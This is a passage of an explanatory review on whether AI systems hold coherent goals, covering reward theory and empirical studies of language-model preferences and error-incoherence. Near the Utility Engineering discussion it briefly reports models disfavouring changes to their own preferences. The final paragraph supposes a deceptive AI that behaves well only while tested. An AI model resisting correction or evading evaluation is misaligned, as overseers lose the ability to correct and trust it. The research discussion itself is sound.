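- Work every day: 3.00
- Play today, then work every day: 3.20
- Play today and tomorrow, then work every day: 3.18

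The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it will face the same choice with the same numbers, so it will play again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan on the list.

Pitis proves that the problem extends beyond these numbers. Suppose we want the combined preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, never to reverse a plan as the animal's did, and to be indifferent between options that are equally good for every goal. If the goals can have different discounts, no combination that ignores the past can meet all three conditions. This is because Harsanyi's theorem requires fixed weights. The combination would have to discount at drive 1's rate when only drive 1's rewards are at stake and at drive 2's rate when only drive 2's are, and it can't have both rates.

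Letting the weights depend on history solves this. Each goal's weight shrinks at that goal's discount rate, so after one day the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent starts working as planned. The animal with two drives would likewise still compare 0.25 with 0.405 when it came time to choose. An agent needs to remember only one extra number for each goal.

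This makes the plan consistent by giving the first day's preferences control over all later days. The weight on play shrinks so quickly that the agent never plays again. Pitis doesn't recommend this for an agent that runs for a long time, because its preferences may change. He suggests letting the influence of old preferences fade. In one of his examples, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. With a slow fade, it plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, slightly less than the 3.20 the agent would get by never playing again.

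### Tasks that need a memory

A Markov reward depends only on the present situation, the action and its immediate result. It is the standard kind of reward in reinforcement learning. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

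One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A robot may go north, south, east or west for ever, but it must not turn. A smaller task shows the difficulty. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and then a hall, and must vacuum either room and mop the other. Call the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the kitchen *a* and *b*, and those for the hall *c* and *d*. The acceptable totals are *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. The unacceptable totals, which come from using the same tool twice, are *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the two acceptable totals can't both be higher than the two unacceptable ones.

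The difficulty disappears if the robot remembers which tool it used in the kitchen and the reward can depend on that. The lower-score rule for weekends also requires memory. If someone wants to raise the lower of their monthly totals for company and rest, the value of a party today depends on how many parties they have already been to that month.

In small, randomly generated environments, Abel and colleagues found that under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks could not be expressed as a Markov reward. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment an agent will end up in may therefore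 be unable to express its task as a Markov reward.

These results are easy to overstate. A designer who wants one particular behaviour can usually write a simple reward for it, giving one point for the desired action in each situation and nothing for any other. The cleaning robot's task is hard to express because it allows two behaviours and forbids mixtures of them.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

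Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. The paper starts with preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything an agent has observed and done.

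If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is always a suitable reward. At each step, the designer can give the agent the change in the utility of its history so far:

reward for step *t* after history *h* = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating each one may require remembering everything that has happened.

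For a Markov reward, a goal has to satisfy a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step *t* in front of both. The axiom requires that

*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × (*u*(A) − *u*(B))

where γ(*t*) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. The step can make the choice between the two futures matter less, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms, and they have put the theorem into the proof-checking language Lean.

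The cleaning robot's task violates the fifth axiom. Mopping the hall is better if the robot has vacuumed the kitchen, and vacuuming the hall is better if it has mopped the kitchen. So whichever way of cleaning the hall is better on its own, one of the two kitchen steps reverses that preference. The procrastinator's preferences also violate the axiom, because a day's delay reduces the value of play and the value of work by different amounts.

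Other goals violate independence, one of the original four axioms. Suppose a courier firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. Plan A delivers 10 parcels and breaks 1. Plan B delivers 20 but breaks 2, which exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose there is an even chance that snow will stop all deliveries. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries and half a breakage, while B averages 10 deliveries and 1 breakage, which is within the limit. The firm now prefers B, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example. Ashby's limits on temperature or blood sugar avoid this problem if they apply to what actually happens rather than to an average, because a utility function can then express them.

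Goals that can't be compared violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means leaving out all such goals. Thornley's case of someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album would be an example, and justice and mercy may be another. A committee with vetoes, like Wentworth's, models such preferences more naturally than a single function does.

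Psychologists have found many ways people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that these findings concern people's behavior rather than their goals. The distinction is fair, but it makes their theorem harder to apply to people and animals, whose choices are often the best evidence we have about their goals.

### A function for every behaviour

If a function can depend on the whole of an agent's history, it becomes too easy to find one. Take any agent that always does the same thing after the same history, and define

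U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent does *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it doesn't

The agent gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximises this function. This is true of a chess champion, a falling stone and a robot that lies on the floor twitching.

We can also write a function that gives the highest score to the exact series of swaps made by the coffee drinker who paid 3 dollars to get back the original cup. If we describe the drinker this way, nobody exploited them, because they wanted those swaps and got them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) follows the AI researcher Rohin Shah in concluding that money-pump arguments don't rule out any behaviour, and so can't by themselves show that an AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Silver and colleagues similarly accept that someone could choose a reward to produce any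 behaviour, but they intend their hypothesis to be much stronger than that.

The fact that some function fits an agent's behaviour is no evidence that the agent has a goal. For example, we could write a function that awards one point for every choice the hungry and thirsty mice made in all 22 sessions. It would fit their behaviour perfectly, but it wouldn't predict what a mouse would do in session 23.

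Describing goals as a function is informative only if we restrict what the function can depend on. If the coffee drinker's function can depend only on their final cup and remaining money, and they prefer more money, then no such function can justify paying 3 dollars for the cup they started with. Accepting the money pump's trades is then a real mistake. Arguments about exploitation need an assumption like this, that the agent cares about results and not the exact path to them. This is reasonable for an AI that developers train by grading its results, but it is an assumption about training that doesn't follow from the axioms.

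AI Impacts argues that pressure to avoid waste will tend to produce ordinary goals. For example, an agent might be indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start wanting to ride a dolphin or wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. This seems right, though AI Impacts adds that the pressure might often be too weak to matter.

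### Short descriptions that predict well

It is more useful to ask how well a function predicts an agent's behaviour and how long the function has to be. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure the first. They imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. They assume the mouse is trying to get the cheese, choose the level of skill that best fits its behaviour, and compare the resulting predictions with random guesses.

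If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guesses. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure doesn't change if we double all the utilities, and it is always zero for a goal the agent can't affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from random. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give that mouse's score a minus sign.

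When nobody knows the agent's goal, researchers can still apply the measure by trying every function in a chosen class. If that class included every function of the agent's history, any agent that never acted at random would get the highest possible score. The score therefore depends on which functions the researchers allow, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* would lead us to expect.

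One way to deal with this is to count the length of the function. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description of the same system. One gives a goal and assumes the system pursues it fairly well, and the other gives a rule for responding to each input. In the paper's most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits (binary digits) to write starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then raises the weight of descriptions that predict the system's behaviour well.

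A thermostat is a borderline case for describing a system by its goal, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "turn on the heating below 20 degrees" are about equally long. A goal doesn't help describe a stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A goal is much more useful for describing the part of Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. A mechanical description would be an enormous list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

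The method can also handle an agent that changes its goal partway through. Orseau and colleagues allow switches between goals and still count the system as an agent if the switches are rare. This approach would suit the hungry and thirsty mice.

The same reasoning can compare a description of an animal that has one goal with a description that has several. Suppose the one-goal description assigns a probability of 0.8 to each choice the animal makes. Adding two more motives raises this to 0.9 but makes the description 20 bits longer. The shorter description therefore starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight. Each choice multiplies the longer description's relative weight by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so it takes the lead after 118 choices. An observer who had seen only fifty should still favor the one-goal description, even if the animal really had all three motives.

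## Do language models' choices follow a single ranking?

An observer may need to see more than a hundred choices to tell whether a subject has one motive or three. Language models are convenient to study this way because researchers can ask them tens of thousands of questions. The first large study of this kind found that a single ranking predicted most of a model's answers. Later tests found more inconsistency, and one found that models wrote no better when their writing could bring about an outcome they preferred.

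### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, since models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

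The results are proportions; for example, a model might choose the parrot over a bicycle in eight tries out of ten. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same method on 144 scenarios, and asking about every pair ten times took 102,960 questions. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, so they asked only about the pairs they expected to be most informative.

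They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the proportions. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, as if its utility wobbled a little each time the question came up. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50 per cent, 1 into 84 per cent and 2 into 98 per cent. Suppose the parrot has an average of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and the bicycle has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The averages differ by 1 and the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible. The researchers then check the predictions on answers they left out of the fitting.

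The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the coffee drinker's, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

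This is good evidence that one ranking describes most of these answers. It is weaker evidence that the models' preferences are complete, because a forced choice can't record a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model could answer decisively out of habit.

The ranking is also far from simple. Listing an average and a spread for each of 500 outcomes takes a thousand numbers. The list could be shorter, because the utility of *N* units of something often fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* very well. The researchers used such curves to calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

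If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of their difference in *b* divided by *a*. A difference of 0.7 in *b* gives a rate of about 2 when *a* is 1, and about 10 when *a* is 0.3. So if a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, the exchange rate will make it appear to value nationalities very unequally, even if its bias between them is modest.

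Other results bear on whether the preferences are fixed, separable or intrinsic. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, much as Gandhi refuses the pill, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that models actively resist such changes. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, even in scenarios not used in the training, which supports separability if the model kept its other abilities. Simple probes could also read the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. The ranking is therefore partly in the model and not only in the observer's description, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

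### When the better option loses

A utility function that fits one set of choices may fail on slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by making some of the same outcomes gradually better or worse. If a model prefers that a town get a decent library rather than a new park, it should also prefer an excellent library to the park.

They used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to write ladders of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They kept only the 100 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, reliably recovered. They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, and a curve passed if the ladder's win rate never fell from one step to the next.

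An average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed across 16 configurations, some of which were the same model with reasoning on or off. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could evidently tell which library was better, yet the better library sometimes did worse than the lesser one when each was compared with the park.

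Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed on 25.3 per cent of curves, the middle one on 54.1 per cent and the largest on 41.3 per cent. Turning reasoning on raised their scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent respectively, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

The test is strict, since a curve fails if it has even one small dip. The closest curve that never changed direction usually matched the observed win rates well, with an average R² of 0.932, where 1 is a perfect match. A statement's place on its ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models' choices mostly followed the ladders, with local reversals.

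In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model always chooses the park, however good the library is, its win rate for the library is zero at every step and never falls. Only 58 per cent of the curves for Opus 4.6 with reasoning showed a statistically clear trend, so at least a fifth of its curves passed without one. The researchers also set the models to always give their most probable answer, so repeating a question adds little information and a slight preference looks like a firm choice.

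Some of the reversals may come from preferential gaps, where the model prefers neither the library nor the park, and making the library slightly better may not change that. When forced to choose, the model could then pick either one at each step. That would still count against a single complete ranking, but it is a milder fault than preferring the library to the park and also the park to the library.

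Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals in topics such as religion and personal freedom, and the fewest in a category on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on only one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom, and four for life and species.

### One noisy ranking or several?

Inconsistent answers could come from a single ranking plus random noise. Researchers use a condition called strong stochastic transitivity to distinguish such noise from more structured inconsistency.

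Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 70 per cent of the time and coffee over juice 80 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose tea over juice at least 80 per cent of the time. If each drink has one score, tea's lead over juice is the sum of its lead over coffee and coffee's lead over juice, so noise should reverse this choice less often than either of the others. If the model chose tea over juice only 75 per cent of the time, it would violate the condition even though it still usually chose tea. At 40 per cent, its choices would also form a cycle, because it would usually choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea.

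In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models with public weights. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

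They measured how far the third percentage fell short of the required level, averaged over all triples, and compared this with the shortfall in simulated answers from one noisy ranking. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. When they held the wording and order constant, it was typically 0.02 to 9 percentage points larger than the simulated one, depending on the model and task.

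Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the answers. This goes slightly too far, because their simulation assumes that every item is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues let the spread of utilities differ between items. Suppose tea, coffee and juice have average utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but tea is much noisier, so the spreads are 4, 0.6 and 0.8. The model will choose tea over coffee 60 per cent of the time, coffee over juice 84 per cent and tea over juice only 69 per cent. That violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 84 per cent for tea over juice, yet the averages still form a single ranking.

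A cycle is harder to explain, because the option with the higher average should win more than half the time even when the spreads are unequal. GPT-OSS 20B, the model that kept collecting useless keys in the maze, chose more often than not to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

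Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and in effect draws one at random for each question. The combined answers can then form a cycle, as a board's votes can even when every member is consistent. They fitted up to five rankings per model and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. Several rankings usually predicted these choices at least as well as one, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

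The number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, which mostly favored children and pregnant women, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly all five. On jokes, Gemma needed about three. Gemma's choices on the moral dilemmas violated strong stochastic transitivity even with only one ranking, so multiple rankings can't fully explain these violations.

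The answers to factual questions give another reason for caution. Denver is the nineteenth largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it forty-first in its main ranking and third in two others that together accounted for 41 per cent of its answers. The model seems to be confused about the facts rather than to have conflicting desires about Denver, and confusion could produce similar patterns in its moral choices.

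If a model's choices followed several rankings, that would count against the claim that it has a single goal. But this would not quite match what shard theory predicts, because the model appears to switch between rankings even when the question stays the same. A model that used one ranking when talking about medicine and another when talking about money would be a closer match.

### Prices on someone else's behalf

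The tests described so far ask which option a model prefers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked for amounts of money instead. They gave six models a short description of someone's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for certain flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how far the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

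If a model's answers come from one utility function, its answers to the two kinds of question should agree. Suppose it answers that the person would pay up to 400 dollars for a morning flight that costs 300, and up to 450 for an evening flight that costs 380. The morning flight leaves the person 100 dollars better off and the evening flight 70, so the evening price would have to fall by 30 dollars to make the two flights equally attractive. If the model answers 60 when asked directly how far the price would have to fall, no single set of values fits all its answers.

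The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would mostly cancel out. They divided the questions into nine groups, with three descriptions of a person for each type of purchase. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, no single utility function fitted the answers in any of the nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted the answers in four of the groups.

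Enough repetitions can expose even a trivial inconsistency, so the size of the mismatch matters more than its existence. The best-fitting values were typically off by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking produced clear preferences for opposite offers.

These are a model's judgments about what somebody else wants, so they are weak evidence about any goal of its own. A travel agent may be bad at guessing what clients would pay and still have clear preferences about their own holidays. The results matter more for developers who want to build an assistant that learns a customer's utility function by asking a language model. Ford and colleagues advise checking such judgments against those of real people.

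### Working for what one prefers

A ranking of outcomes is a goal in the ordinary sense only if it influences what an agent does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer.

The researchers began by repeating the forced choices with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people from various countries, saving the lives of various animals, and political policies. For each model and domain, they fitted a ranking and tested it on choices they had left out. It predicted 94.4 per cent of these on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case. By the standard of the earlier work, these models had very coherent preferences.

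The models then entered a writing competition. They wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

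In 8,400 such comparisons, the judges had almost no tendency to favour the writing done for preferred outcomes. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The researchers used similar comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse on these tasks and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
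| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for maximum effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A plain request for effort clearly improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations. It lengthened the essays by about 17 words on average and the failure reports by about 66, and it improved features such as the depth of an essay's argument. Offering a preferred outcome lengthened the essays by less than one word. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and offering to save a thousand human lives produced no better writing than offering nothing.

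Zhou and Ackerman compared the entries written for preferred outcomes with entries written for a children's hospital, without a request for effort. The judges favoured the entries for preferred outcomes in 48.6 per cent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a request for effort to the hospital prompt easily improved the writing, so the models were not already writing as well as they could, and a preferred outcome had room to improve it too.

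The models may also have recognised that the sponsor was imaginary. The researchers can reply that harmful outcomes made the writing worse in the same kind of competition. But this proves only that the models took account of the stated outcome. Developers train models to avoid helping with things like weapons, and that training might affect the writing even if a model thought the whole story was invented. Ackerman has added a better reply, that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion, though a model needn't write down everything that affects its answer.

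The models may also have had real preferences but treated them as irrelevant to the quality of their work. A good surgeon may like some patients more than others and still operate equally carefully on all of them. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the subject, so equal effort might show that this training worked. On this reading, preferences could still affect what a model chooses to do. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues that found something like this. Models' preferences matched their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on their performance.

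In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, how motivated they were to do various tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The models rated coding tasks high and tedious tasks, such as counting to a billion, low, and they gave similar ratings when asked again. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and do it, and they tended to choose the one they had rated higher.

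The models' ratings of tasks also predicted how well they did them, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.41 between rating and quality as judged by a language model. Nahum and colleagues consider this comparable to results for people. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in quality, and the ratings were compared across different tasks. A model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion may just be correctly predicting that it won't finish. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what depended on it.

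Nahum and colleagues also added incentives to the prompts. Offering 1,000 dollars for one of two tasks made models more likely to choose that task, but encouraging prompts did not consistently improve their work. Discouraging prompts did make it worse, though one of them included a statement that there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, because a model's stated preferences can predict which task it picks and still have little influence on how well it does the task.

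This bears most directly on the claim that a goal is intrinsic. The rankings belong to the models in the sense that they predict the models' answers and probes can find them inside the network. But people who want something for its own sake usually do more than choose it when asked. Zhou and Ackerman tested only a few kinds of writing and none of the most capable models, so their result can't rule out preferences that motivate agents in other settings. It does show that coherent answers are not enough to establish that a model pursues what it ranks highest.

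### The same tests on people

People don't follow a single ranking perfectly either. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles in people's choices in 1969. According to Ford and colleagues' summary of later research, people violate a single ranking mostly when options are nearly equal in value, and large violations are rare once researchers allow for noise. By this measure, the largest models in *Utility Engineering* look roughly as consistent as people, and GPT-OSS 20B looks less consistent, given its strong preference between the old woman and the athlete.

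Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that even people have no single scale for comparing all their options. They think we compare options only by reference to some particular value, which may depend on our current goals or state. If they are right, a model that doesn't follow one ranking across religion, money and pandas may be failing a test that people would also fail.

When deciding whether to gamble, some models follow the standard theory of rational choice more closely than people do. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied better with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when allowed to reason. One of these models, the small Qwen3-4B, accepted or refused gambles almost exactly according to their average payout, and showed little of people's usual tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But when the prompt told models to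 feel mild fear, they never gambled. Fear makes people more cautious too, though seldom so completely. The effect of the prompt on models suggests that a model's ranking may be consistent within one prompt but quite different in the next.

Most of the newer tests lack a human comparison. Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers to the moral dilemmas and found one ranking that protected the vulnerable and a less common one that protected people of high status. But those answers came from many people, so the rankings may belong to different individuals. Ajayi and colleagues tested their ladders only on models. Ford and colleagues point out that people's stated prices also change with the wording of the question. Zhou and Ackerman did not run their competition with human writers. Most people would presumably try harder to save a thousand lives than to save none, but a professional translator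 who always works carefully might not translate any better with lives at stake.

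## Do more capable systems pursue goals more consistently?

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers to questions whether it will keep working towards a goal once it has started. They have to watch what it does over many attempts or many steps. People who picture a paperclip maximiser usually assume that more capable systems pursue goals more consistently. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite, that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

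### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 scientists who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them compiled a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entries judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent.

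The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined several things. Raters had to judge both how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. By the first standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google, which pursues advertising revenue, better search results, cheap electricity and much else. Those goals may hardly conflict. The survey therefore couldn't distinguish entities with complicated goals from entities that undermine themselves.

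Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and seem less so only because people understand fewer of their reasons. He added that a less coherent agent could be more effective. If its raw ability rises from 10 to 30 while the share it applies coherently falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the ability it applies coherently still rises from 8 to 15. He called the survey a pilot, and it is best read as the source of a hypothesis.

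### Two ways of being wrong

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

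Suppose two models have to guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, equally often | 103 or 109 | 99 or 103 |
| Average guess | 106 | 101 |
| Bias² | 36 | 1 |
| Variance | 9 | 4 |
| Error | 45 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 80% |

The larger model's guesses are closer on average and scatter less, so its total error is a ninth of the smaller model's. But its error-incoherence is four times as high, because its bias has fallen much faster than its variance.

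The same idea works for multiple-choice questions, with probabilities in place of numbers. If the answer is C, a model that always chooses B is biased, while one that switches between A, B and D has high variance. Hägele and colleagues connect bias with the traditional fear that an AI will consistently pursue something its developers didn't want. They connect variance with industrial accidents, and their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

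### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested models on multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), on SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software, and on questions such as whether a model would accept being switched off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind today's best. The team generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they prompted each model with ten different sets of worked examples, three times each. For SWE-bench, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, so two attempts that failed the same number of tests could still count as inconsistent if they failed different ones.

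Hägele and colleagues' firmest finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question, separating those longer than the median from those that were shorter. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, though both groups were about equally accurate. Yet when they allowed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. Perhaps a model reasons for unusually long when it has already lost track of the problem.

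Larger Qwen3 models did better on questions at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bigger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably. If this held for powerful AI, it would be good news, because a system that was very good at reaching the wrong target would be more dangerous.

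Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. If the larger model in the sweets example averages four guesses, its variance falls from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. Averaging works well for quiz answers, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

### What the critics said

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how well a system pursues a goal when it succeeds. One imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but its total error is so small that it could be extremely good at achieving its goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question, by contrast, has an error-incoherence of zero. Skilful play can also be unpredictable. Choosing at random is the best defence against a clever opponent in rock-paper-scissors,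 but it could look like confusion by this measure.

Bias need not come from a wrong goal either. One of the small networks might stop halfway down the slope because it wasn't good enough to continue. The rapid fall in bias may therefore show only that bigger networks were more skilful, which weakens the encouraging interpretation of that experiment.

The result about longer reasoning might come from the questions rather than the models. For some questions, only one answer has a short argument in its favour, while several others can be defended at length. Answers reached through long arguments would then vary more, whoever was answering. The comparison of attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate why error-incoherence rises.

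Critics also thought the paper overemphasised the cases in which larger models were less consistent, since consistency stayed level or improved with size in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, and that two of the three main comparisons show a clear rise in error-incoherence. But those two are the survey of opinions and the networks imitating an optimiser, and the evidence from actual language models is mixed.

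The researchers accepted the criticism of their terminology. One agreed that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, because it could equally mean making few errors, or making similar errors throughout a single piece of work. Their measure covers only whether errors are similar across separate attempts. Another admitted having written the blog post too hastily. The team revised it to distinguish error-incoherence from the total amount of error and from how consistent a model is when it succeeds. They now describe the results more modestly, as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, and describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

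They still defended the measure, arguing that developers try hard to reduce total error but not particularly to change its composition, so it is reasonable to ask what the remaining failures will look like. They also argued that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. The critics are more convincing on this last point, because an AI that behaved well whenever people were testing it would make only ordinary mistakes in the tests, and these could easily be scattered.

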